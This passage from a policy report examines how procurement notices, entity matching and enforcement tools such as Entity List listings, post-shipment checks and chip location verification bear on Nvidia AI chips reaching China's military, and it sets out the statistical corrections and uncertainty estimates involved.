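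Brussee tested civilian government sites but not the PLA's procurement platform or the universities' own pages. His figures therefore show how access is changing in general, but they don't measure the share of tenders that has disappeared.

Company data has also become harder to get, which affects the later steps of an audit. Foreign users lost access to the company database Qichacha and the financial data service Wind in 2022 and 2023. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number, which made many American government reports hard to verify. C4ADS had also used Qichacha for a report on defence trade between China and Russia. MERICS, a Berlin research institute, found in *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* that the authorities require private data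 providers to restrict foreign access. In February 2025 China's internet regulator added rules on sharing military information online, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

The PLA still has a reason to publish notices, because it wants offers from companies it doesn't already know. But a fall in the number of notices naming Nvidia chips could now mean fewer purchases, more cautious wording or fewer published notices, and the count alone can't distinguish between these causes.

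### From request to delivery

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 notices published in 2024 name the A100. Of these, 70 are awards and 30 are plans or failed tenders. Suppliers deliver on 50 of the awards. In 15 of those 50 cases, the chips had entered China before October 2022, when it was still legal to sell them there. That leaves 35 notices that point to an unlawful import. An auditor can usually count the notices and the awards, but not the deliveries or the unlawful imports.

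The records in WireScreen's study document suppliers agreeing to provide chips but not final delivery, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. John Costello, who wrote the study, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. A fair number of the awards likely ended in deliveries, since suppliers want to be paid, but records that stop at the award can't prove this irrefutably.

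A supplier that wins an award may not find the chips, or may substitute others. Some bidders also lie, which is one reason the PLA publishes penalties. A firm that promises H100s in 2025 may never have had a source for them.

Old stock casts more doubt on whether a sale was illegal than on whether it happened. American rules also cover transfers inside China, so a resale to a listed university in 2025 can be illegal even if the chip was imported lawfully in 2022. But a lawful import means that the chip may not have been smuggled, and that tighter border checks would not have stopped the sale.

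An audit can also miss a real purchase. In late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a building contract worth 2.56 million yuan to a telecoms design institute. The Wire China reports that the contract also called for four Nvidia workstations. CSET's later filter would probably have misclassified a notice like that, because "construction" in a title counts against an AI purchase. If the language model had given the same result as the title check, nobody would have read the notice. Finding it would not have settled whether the sale needed a licence, because a workstation may contain only chips below the control thresholds.

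Filters can also include notices wrongly. The title check counts words such as "software", "analysis" and "experiment" as evidence of AI. CSET does not publish how many notices passed the opening search or what share of the irrelevant ones the later steps wrongly kept. If those figures were, for illustration, 20,000 and 1 per cent, about 170 of the 2,857 awards in CSET's collection would not belong there.

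### False and missed matches

An audit can match the wrong firm when names are common and miss a firm that has changed its name. Outdated ownership data can cause either error. For example, Sugon sold its stake in Suma in 2019, so a database with 2018 shareholdings would still link the two.

Until recently, outsiders had almost no way to compare matching methods on this kind of data. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) provides a public test of 756,000 pairs of records from 293 sources, which analysts labelled as the same party or different ones. A rule-based method scored 91.3 per cent, and the best language models scored 98 to 99 per cent. The rules matched too many records, while the language models had trouble with names written in two different scripts, a problem an audit faces when it compares a Chinese award notice with an English list.

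A matching method that scores 99 per cent on pairs can still do poorly in an audit, because an auditor compares each supplier with every name on the list. Suppose the chance of a false match is one in 100,000 in any one comparison. Against the roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List, the chance that an unlisted supplier matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1300, or about 1.3 per cent. At one in 10,000 it would be about 12 per cent, which is more than the 8 per cent coverage that CSET found in 2021.

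### Correcting the match rate

Three quantities determine the correction. The observed match rate, m, is the share of suppliers that the auditor has matched to a list. The recognition rate, r, is the chance that the auditor recognises a supplier that really is listed. The false-match rate, f, is the chance that the auditor matches a supplier that isn't. If true coverage is c, the observed matches are the listed suppliers recognised plus the unlisted ones matched by mistake:

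m = r × c + f × (1 − c)

Solving for c gives:

c = (m − f) ÷ (r − f)

If 8 per cent of suppliers match (m), and the auditor recognises 70 per cent of listed suppliers (r) and wrongly matches 1 per cent of unlisted ones (f), true coverage is (m − f) ÷ (r − f) = 0.07 ÷ 0.69, or about 10 per cent. In a group of 273 suppliers, about 28 are listed. The auditor recognises around 20 of them and wrongly matches two or three others, which gives the 22 matches observed. Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan-Gladen correction after a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

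| Recognition rate r | False-match rate f | True coverage when m = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 7.9% |
| 70% | 1% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 14.3% |
| 70% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 70% | 5% | 4.6% |

An error in the false-match rate, f, affects the answer far more than an equal error in the recognition rate, r. Near the example values of r = 70 per cent and f = 1 per cent, an error of one percentage point in f moves the answer by 1.3 points, while the same error in r moves it by 0.15. The difference arises because most suppliers are unlisted, so there are many more chances to make a false match than to miss a true one.

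*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a scanner that caught 82.5 per cent of the flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of the sound ones. The scanner flagged 26.1 per cent of all add-ons, and correcting for these errors raised that only to 26.5 per cent. But if a name matcher with the same error rates had matched 8 per cent of suppliers, true coverage would be only 2.9 per cent.

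The formula is unreliable when the match rate, m, is close to the false-match rate, f. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical testing, notes that the result is negative if m is lower than f. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which applies the correction to police crash reports, warns that where the formula is known to fail, uncertainty about false positives matters more than anything else. An audit that finds 2 per cent coverage should check each match by hand instead of using the formula.

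The correction also assumes that r and f are the same for every supplier. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own use of the method, which applied error rates from 164 labelled pairs to 65,704. The assumption is almost certainly false for Chinese suppliers, because a state conglomerate has a well-known English name and a long list of aliases, while a reseller in Changsha may have neither. Suppose an auditor matches 4 per cent of the small private firms and f is 1 per cent. If the auditor uses an r of 95 per cent from a test on famous companies, the corrected figure is 3.2 per cent. If the true r for small firms is 50 per cent, the figure should be 6.1 per cent. The auditor should therefore estimate the rates separately for each type of supplier. Coverage by contract value needs even more care, because missing one conglomerate could change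 it more than missing fifty small firms.

Matching errors are still unlikely to overturn the finding that most suppliers are unlisted. If an auditor observes 8 per cent coverage and f is 1 per cent, true coverage could be 50 per cent only if r were 15 per cent, meaning that the auditor missed 85 per cent of the listed firms, including many with familiar names. Whether subsidiaries count as listed matters about as much as any plausible matching error, since counting suppliers with listed parents raised coverage for one American list to about 16.5 per cent.

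### How many records to check by hand

An auditor estimates r from suppliers that are actually listed and f from suppliers that aren't. Someone who reads Chinese has to sort suppliers into these two groups using registry codes, addresses and former names, without seeing the matcher's results.

With samples of 100 listed and 400 unlisted suppliers, uncertainty about r and f would add a margin of about ±1.8 percentage points to the 10 per cent estimate, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Reducing the margin to ±1 point would take about 400 listed and 1,200 unlisted suppliers. A sample of 100 unlisted suppliers is too small because, even if it contained no false matches, the true false-match rate could be as high as 3 per cent, and the estimate could be anywhere from 7.5 to 11.4 per cent.

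Finding the 100 listed suppliers takes the most work. If coverage is 10 per cent, a random draw would need about 1,000 suppliers to include that many. A quicker method would be to start from the Entity List, find the Chinese names of 100 listed parties and run those through the matcher. But the parties whose Chinese names are easiest to find are also the easiest to match, so this method would overestimate r.

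The sample would be larger than a group of 273, so checking all 273 by hand is less work and makes the formula unnecessary. The correction is more useful for the 1,560 winners or 3,789 bidders in CSET's newer collection. Even there, checking every positive match by hand takes little work and removes the false ones, so the auditor only needs to estimate how many listed firms the search missed.

CSET's 2025 study, C4ADS's fact sheet and WireScreen's announcement publish neither r nor f.

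### Notices compared with all smuggled chips

C4ADS counted 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutes over six and a half months. Estimates of all the chips smuggled into China are thousands of times larger. The newest is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks AI development. Its median estimate for the total through the end of 2025 is the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

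Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. The first starts with indictments and press investigations of chips diverted from lawful supply chains outside China. It discounts these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales them up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handles. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

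The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling for 2024 only. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that estimate through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
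| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model for its black-market estimate.

Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25 per cent, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote gives the top of the range as 60. At 10 per cent, the true total is ten times what investigators have seen, and at 80 per cent it is a quarter more. The amount of computing power in the detected cases is also uncertain. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 89 per cent of the alleged total. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors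 allege that staff diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but they explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the roughly 136,000 chips the company imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at its sites.

Later reporting may raise the total. In November 2026 EconoTimes relayed reports that at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies through a single network, three times the value in the Supermicro indictment. But some of those chips may already be in Epoch AI's tally under another name.

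People who cite ranges like these may leave out part of them. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 per cent of the AI training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. The Wire China reported CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips alongside "up to 40 percent" of training compute, which is the top of CNAS's range.

Epoch AI also estimates the number of physical chips, which makes for a fairer comparison with C4ADS's count. Its median for 2025 is 280,000, or about 150,000 over six and a half months. C4ADS's 56 chips would be about one in 2,700 of those, and about one in 1,100 even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Even if each of WireScreen's 540 records had been for eight chips, they would total 4,320, less than 1 per cent of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median through 2025. The National University of Defense Technology's cluster of 474 nodes could add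 about 3,800 more, if every node had eight chips.

The difference comes mostly from who publishes purchase notices. Chinese notices cover universities, state bodies and the unclassified part of the armed forces. Private companies don't have to advertise their purchases, and Epoch AI's tally includes a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a maker of electrical appliances.

### Why the notices cannot give a total

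To estimate the total number of chips bought, an auditor would have to divide the number found in procurement notices by the share of purchases that appear in them. Nobody knows that share, and it surely differs between a university, a missile institute and an internet company. Many notices also give no quantity, and one purchase can appear three times, as a plan, a tender and an award.

Ecologists count animals with a method that could get around part of this problem. If one team finds 60 notices, another finds 50, and 15 are in both sets, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200. The method could estimate how many published notices both teams missed. It couldn't count secret contracts, which neither team could find. The teams would also have to work independently and compare their lists, but the main collections are mostly closed.

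Claims that don't depend on a total are much safer. One genuine notice shows that a PLA laboratory asked for H100s, even if other records are missing. The claim that demand has persisted is also well supported, because requests for restricted chips keep appearing years after the controls began, in collections that different groups assembled. An award notice is good evidence of the winning supplier's identity, especially if the auditor has the supplier's Unified Social Credit Code. BIS's later listing of Sitonholy is independent support for taking the names in award notices seriously, though it doesn't prove that the firm delivered under its PLA contract.

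Claims about shares and trends are weaker. The claim that most suppliers in these notices are unlisted would remain true despite any plausible matching error. But to show that the PLA is buying more through shell companies than it used to, an audit would need a steady rate of publication and the same search method every year.

### Who benefits from which figure

WireScreen sells data and benefits if readers mistake procurement requests for acquisitions, so an audit can use its counts but should check whether its wording presents requests as completed purchases.

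CSET and C4ADS make policy arguments, though they don't sell screening software. McFaul and Bresnick argue that Washington should limit China's access, and they published their summary of PLA chip requests just before a House committee took up bills on chip exports in April 2026. They also say their documents don't let them assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. That admission weakens their case, which is a good reason to trust their account of the documents. C4ADS, whose headline count may include chips from a tender, wants stricter checks on intermediaries.

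Nvidia has the opposite interest. Its spokesperson called it "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", which leaves open whether the PLA has the chips. Nvidia's figure is no better supported than the ones it was responding to, since auditors see only the notices that buyers publish. Nvidia has much better information, because it knows its sales to distributors and its staff have inspected at least one large Chinese installation, the appliance maker's. A count based on those records would be better evidence than any number of tenders, although outsiders would want to check it too.

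### Checking someone else's data

Outsiders can check very little of this evidence, because most of the collections are closed or open only on request. Even a reader who obtains a procurement notice may be unable to access the company registry used to support an ownership claim. As foreign access shrinks, more researchers have to rely on the few vendors that still have the data, and those vendors' products become more valuable.

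An independent archive can show what a page contained on a given date, but this doesn't work for every site. Brussee used records from the Wayback Machine, the largest public web archive, to work out when Anhui began blocking foreign visitors. This suggests that the province was also blocking the archive's requests, in which case the archive has no usable copies of the blocked sites from after October 2022.

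Publishing links to sources lets readers verify a claim, but it also shows officials which pages to remove. Chinese officials have described foreigners mining open records as a security risk, and the Xinjiang pages disappeared after the UN had cited them. CSET's file of 2020 notices, which hides where they came from, is a reasonable compromise. Readers can check how CSET interpreted the notices but have to trust that they are genuine.

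## What audit findings can change in enforcement

A researcher who finds an unlisted company selling chips to the PLA can publish its name, but that does not restrict the company. The company is restricted only if BIS acts or an exporter refuses to sell to it, and both will want more information than an award notice contains.

### The committee that decides

The End-User Review Committee decides which names go on the Entity List and the Military End User List. Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any of these departments can propose a name but outsiders can't, so a researcher first has to interest an official at one of the departments.

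The committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating a proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. A majority can add a name to the list. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to a more senior interdepartmental committee, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President.

The 30 days don't include the slow part, when a department has to notice the firm, gather evidence and write up the case before the chair circulates a proposal. That work has no deadline. BIS listed Sitonholy, the Tianjin reseller, about two years after it won its contract with a PLA cyber unit. It listed Nettrix more than five years after former Sugon executives founded the company.

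A firm that BIS lists by mistake needs more votes to get off the list than BIS needed to put it on. A listed party writes to the chair, and the departments vote to the same timetable, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote. The export regulations allow no appeal. If each of four departments independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, the chance of getting the at least three votes needed to add a name would be 82 per cent, while the chance of getting all four votes needed to remove one would be 41 per cent. Real departments talk to each other, so the difference is probably smaller.

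According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee also reviews the whole Entity List every year, and its procedures call for research into whether names and addresses are accurate and whether to add affiliates. Procurement records could help a good deal with this research, because award notices and registry filings contain the Chinese names, former names and addresses that the entries often lack.

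### What a procurement record proves

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list an organisation when it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has been involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. BIS restates this test in its Affiliates Rule.

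Adding a firm to the Entity List requires reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved in activity contrary to American interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This is a much lower bar than proof of a violation. An award notice provides specific facts because it names the supplier, buyer, item and date. Delivery matters less here than it does for showing an enforcement gap, because a firm that agreed to supply H100s to a PLA unit and then failed to find any has still shown that it was willing. It is usually harder to show that the activity is contrary to American interests. A contract for marine data analysis, for example, is specific, but it is hard to say what such activity it reveals.

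| Action | What it needs | What an award notice contributes |
|---|---|---|
| An exporter questions a customer | A warning sign | Enough by itself |
| BIS lists the supplier | Reasonable cause, from specific facts | Often most of the case, if the buyer is military and the item is sensitive |
| BIS fines somebody | A sale or transfer that broke the rules | A lead, since it shows neither delivery nor where the goods came from |
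| A court convicts somebody | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | A lead |

A tender names no supplier, but it can support listing the buyer, which has told BIS who it is and what it wants.

### Records that came before a listing

Sitonholy is the clearest case of a public record preceding a listing, because its PLA contract showed the same kind of conduct that BIS later listed it for. Beijing Institute of Technology also won military AI contracts shortly before its listing, but its defence ties were already well known, so the contracts probably made little difference to the decision to list it.

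Neither case shows that BIS used the records. BIS gives its reasons in a sentence or two in its notices and doesn't disclose the evidence, so an outsider can establish only the order of events.

No published prosecution appears to have started from a Chinese procurement notice. The Supermicro case concerns goods that left lawful channels before any Chinese bidder could offer them. Procurement records cover the buyer's end of the supply chain, and someone with legal powers has to connect them to the diversion.

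### What BIS has been able to check

Two audits by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, show how well BIS does the work that follows. The first, *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), took a statistical sample of 76 from the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022. The auditors found none approved in violation of the regulations and called the process adequate.

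That is reassuring about procedure, within limits. The auditors gave a margin of error of zero, but finding no errors in a sample of 76 applications can't rule out errors in the rest. If the sample had been a simple random one, the true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent, or about 530 applications, at the auditors' 90 per cent confidence level. The audited period also ended a week before the October 2022 chip controls, so the audit doesn't cover them.

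The more serious limit is that the audit tested whether officials applied the lists correctly, which reveals little about whether the lists named the right companies. The auditors searched the Consolidated Screening List to check whether BIS had approved a suitable end user, so an unlisted company with ten PLA contracts would have passed.

The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), is much less favourable. It examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. In these visits, BIS officers check that exported goods are where they should be.

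| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved verifications | 642 |
| Left open in BIS's tracking system | 99 |
| Of those, never carried out | 23 |
| Of those, not closed on time | 76 |
| Of the 76, open for more than a year | 38 |

Because of the delays, staff had not added Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results to BIS's internal watch list in 13 cases, and had not opened a preliminary investigation in five. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the tracking system couldn't send reminders and supervisors had to look up each case by hand.

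The inspector general says that officers check less than 1 per cent of exports to China and Hong Kong. The audit's figures show 642 checks for about 9.35 million exports, or about 0.007 per cent. Most of those exports were ordinary goods that needed no licence, so officers must have checked a higher share of sensitive shipments, but the audit doesn't give that share.

Both recommendations were for better monitoring, and BIS accepted them. It objected to the finding that it had "not taken adequate action", arguing that visits are only one part of enforcement. That's a reasonable objection to the wording. The auditors replied that visits are the main way BIS confirms that nobody has diverted the goods.

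Even a perfect programme of this kind would miss most smuggled chips, because it covers only goods that exporters declared for China or Hong Kong. A server declared for Malaysia and then moved to Shenzhen isn't among the 9.35 million. Award notices could help BIS decide whom to visit, for instance by showing that a distributor sells to defence universities, but the audit left the choice of targets to a separate review.

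BIS's workload has also grown. Tom's Hardware reports in *US government relies on outdated manual processes to enforce restrictions* that the Entity List went from 218 names in 2018 to 787 in 2023, while officials relied on a licensing system designed in 2006. Those totals almost certainly cover only Chinese entries, since the whole list had 3,396 by 2025. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but export control researchers Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that to close the gap in resources.

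### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which the press reported on 1 June, exposed a different kind of enforcement gap. It confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries also need a licence for advanced chips.

That requirement dates from November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule's requirements. This made it unclear whether the older requirement still applied, and BIS took a year to confirm that it did.

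NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many advanced chips went to those subsidiaries in the meantime. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) treats the guidance as an admission that American firms had made illicit sales. *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the requirement remained fully in force, which would make unlicensed sales violations. But BIS would have trouble punishing an exporter for misreading BIS's own unclear announcement.

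The guidance also pointed exporters to BIS's procedure for reporting their own violations. FDD, which favours tighter controls, complained that BIS had set no new due-diligence duties for chip producers. A procurement audit would not have found this gap, because the buyers were mostly private companies outside China and the error was in the American rules.

### Customer checks by exporters

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that exporters usually collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date and declared affiliations. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose also collecting the names of the beneficial owners and directors, each owner's percentage stake, the intended use and the address where the chips will run. The exporter would then screen this information against the lists, probably with a commercial platform.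 WireScreen, one of the platforms Avellar and Grunewald name, would gain from such a requirement.

Award records show who the customer's own customers are, which none of these documents do. Several patterns from the audits would make sensible warning signs: a reseller that regularly wins bids at listed universities, a food trader that suddenly became a chip distributor, or a new company that shares telephone numbers with a listed one. BIS guidance already treats an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business as a red flag.

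Exporters have little incentive to search these records, though. A chip designer or server maker isn't liable for what a reseller does later unless it has "knowledge" of the diversion. An exporter that finds a red flag in Chinese tenders has to investigate it, and may lose business to competitors that never search. BIS forbids "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding information, but it's unclear whether failing to read public notices in Chinese would count. If the US government wants exporters to use this data, it will probably have to require them to.

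On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A new compliance chief will report to the board and to Jensen Huang, who is back as chief executive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes joining the monitoring programme as a condition of official partner status.

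Losing that status would hurt a cloud company, but the condition doesn't apply to the small Chinese firms that assemble servers and bid for university contracts. Some of these firms are also Nvidia partners, and at least one has signed a promise not to sell Nvidia products to blacklisted customers. Nvidia could check such promises against published contract awards at little cost.

### A reseller with 13 employees

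These judgements are hard in cases like that of Shanghai Pusai Electronics, the tiny Nvidia partner that won a PLA workstation contract and advertised H100-compatible servers. In a hypothetical order, it asks a distributor in Taiwan for 40 workstation graphics cards, all below the control thresholds.

A name search finds nothing, and the sale is probably lawful without a licence. But if the distributor has seen the award, it has to ask who the cards are for, and it could also ask where the H100s for those servers would come from. Pusai might answer that "compatible" describes only the chassis, and that could well be true.

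The distributor can then refuse the sale, apply to BIS for a licence, or sell on condition that Pusai names each final customer. Many distributors would refuse, because the profit on 40 cards is small and the possible penalty is large. Refusing would be unfair to Pusai if its answers were honest.

BIS has more options:

- It can demand sales records from Nvidia and its distributors, which would settle more than any further search of Chinese websites.
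- It can send an officer to see where earlier shipments went. If Pusai won't cooperate, BIS records the check as unverified and adds the firm to its watch list, so that later licence applications get more scrutiny.
- The committee can decide to inform particular exporters by letter that they need a licence, without publishing a listing.
- It can list Pusai.

A listing would be premature on the public evidence. The records request should come first, and if it turned up H100s, BIS would also have a case against whoever supplied them. A letter also avoids revealing to every other reseller which notice attracted attention.

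### What each remedy would have caught

Remedies can be compared by whether each would have stopped or exposed the purchases in the audited cases. In the table, country-wide licensing means requiring a licence for a chip regardless of who in China buys it.

| Case | More listings | Ownership rule | Country-wide licensing | Duties on resellers and data centres | Chip location checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
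| Two H200s for Northwestern Polytechnical | Only by naming the seller | No | Already applied | If a bound seller handled them | Possibly |
| Three H100s for Shenzhen University | Only by naming the seller | No | Already applied | If a bound seller handled them | Possibly |
| Sixteen H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical rented | Only by naming the provider | No | Applied if the servers were in China | If the servers were abroad | Would show the country, not the user |
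| Huawei's and SMIC's unlisted subsidiaries | Yes, one at a time | Yes | For chips only | Little | No |
| Nettrix, Changkuai and Rithmax | Yes, one at a time | Changkuai at most | For chips only | If they buy from bound sellers | For tracked chips |
| Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia | No, as it is American | No | No, as the goods went elsewhere | Yes | Only if the chips moved |

Adding more buyers to the Entity List would have done very little. Of the seven purchases and rentals for which Baptista reported prices in Reuters, four were by a university already on the list, and the other three were of chips that needed a licence whoever bought them. An ownership rule would have caught none of the seven. Both measures matter more for goods that unlisted Chinese firms can buy freely, such as network equipment, chipmaking parts and weaker processors.

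Country-wide licensing is the only remedy here that addresses the argument that the PLA benefits from American chips through civilian models such as DeepSeek's. Newsday reported that when the administration approved H200 sales in January 2026, a group of Democratic senators objected that the chips could aid China's military and its cyberattacks. But a licence requirement doesn't detect violations, and if the H100s in the procurement records reached China, they did so despite such a requirement.

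The remaining remedies apply between the factory and the Chinese bidder. Legal obligations on resellers and data centres, combined with location checks, could have caught more of the chip cases in the table than any other remedy. They are also the least tested, so the comparison somewhat overstates their effectiveness.

### Checking where a chip is

Advanced chips contain a secret cryptographic key, with which a chip can prove its identity to a distant server. If the server sends a message and times the reply, it can also limit how far away the chip is, because no signal in an optical fibre travels faster than about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so for a round trip of t milliseconds:

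distance ≤ 100 × t kilometres

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. If a chip replies to a Singapore server within one millisecond, it is at most 100 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there can't reply in under 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away.

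Avellar and Grunewald describe two better attacks. A smuggler could use a fast private line to fool a checker who assumed slower internet routes, or could take over one of the timing servers. They estimate the system would cost under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia's own version is due first on Blackwell chips.

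Nvidia's location verification tool covers 100,000 processors, but the company has given no start date for the new requirement, and CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, but not a civilian laboratory from a military one in the same city, so the checks can't detect a licensed H200 changing hands inside Beijing. They also can't locate a chip in a warehouse or on a lorry, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply.

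A cruder method is to ask for chips back. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy or consulate. If a share d of the owner's chips has gone missing, the chance that n requests include at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 29 requests give a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. If the 37 per cent of Megaspeed's imported chips that Nvidia didn't find at its sites were in fact missing, seven requests would have been enough for the same chance. The method needs a registry of who owns each chip, which doesn't exist, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake.

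In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants replaced servers they had shipped to China with dummies carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to switch the machines on as well as check the labels and serial numbers. The two researchers rate inspections, return requests and timing checks as highly effective, customer checks as moderately effective and document checks as weak, but these ratings are their own judgements and nobody has tested them in the field.

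### Costs and objections

A wrongly listed firm can lose its American suppliers at once and then needs a unanimous vote to get them back. Matching errors make this a real risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also list an address without naming anyone if the place has a high risk of diversion. The licence requirement then covers every company that uses the address, including an innocent tenant.

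A listing also harms civilian research because it covers a university's civilian departments. Country-wide licensing goes further and covers every hospital and weather laboratory in China. The US government has accepted this argument about research when the harm fell on American companies. Since October 2022, those companies have not needed a licence to share controlled chip technology with Chinese nationals working in the United States, because officials judged that access to their talent outweighed the risk. In 2024 the inspector general didn't dispute that decision but asked BIS for a plan to limit leaks.

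Lost sales are easier to count. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in a single quarter. The timing servers for location checks cost far less, at $12.5 million a year, which is a good argument for trying those checks before broader bans. Refusals based on award records cost less in total, but small resellers would bear most of the cost.

The most direct objection to procurement audits is that buyers learn to disclose less. Some already label Nvidia chips as "domestic", and officials have removed notices and blocked foreign readers. Each listing that visibly follows a published tender gives buyers another reason to write vaguer tenders. BIS can use the same evidence without publicising it, through private letters, licence refusals and better-chosen inspections, but then outsiders can't see whether it acted, or whether it acted against the right firm.

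### Chip-tracking bills in Congress

A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it within days, according to the Reuters report *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling and would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. It also contains the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The bill is not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

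The tracking duties come from the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that a House committee approved the act unanimously in March 2026, that by July lawmakers were moving it and two other chip measures into the defence bill, and that Beijing objected.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce a year from enactment to choose a method, such as on-site audits or timing checks, and require it for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the good point that the text calls for "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows the date can borrow or fake the missing machines. The released bill may differ from the March text, but under either, chips already in China would presumably stay untracked.

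The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require its own tracking software makes his account more credible.

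The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. BIS's November rule already requires licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies, but BIS could withdraw that rule itself, as it suspended the Affiliates Rule during trade talks, while undoing a statute would take a vote in Congress. Lawmakers would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
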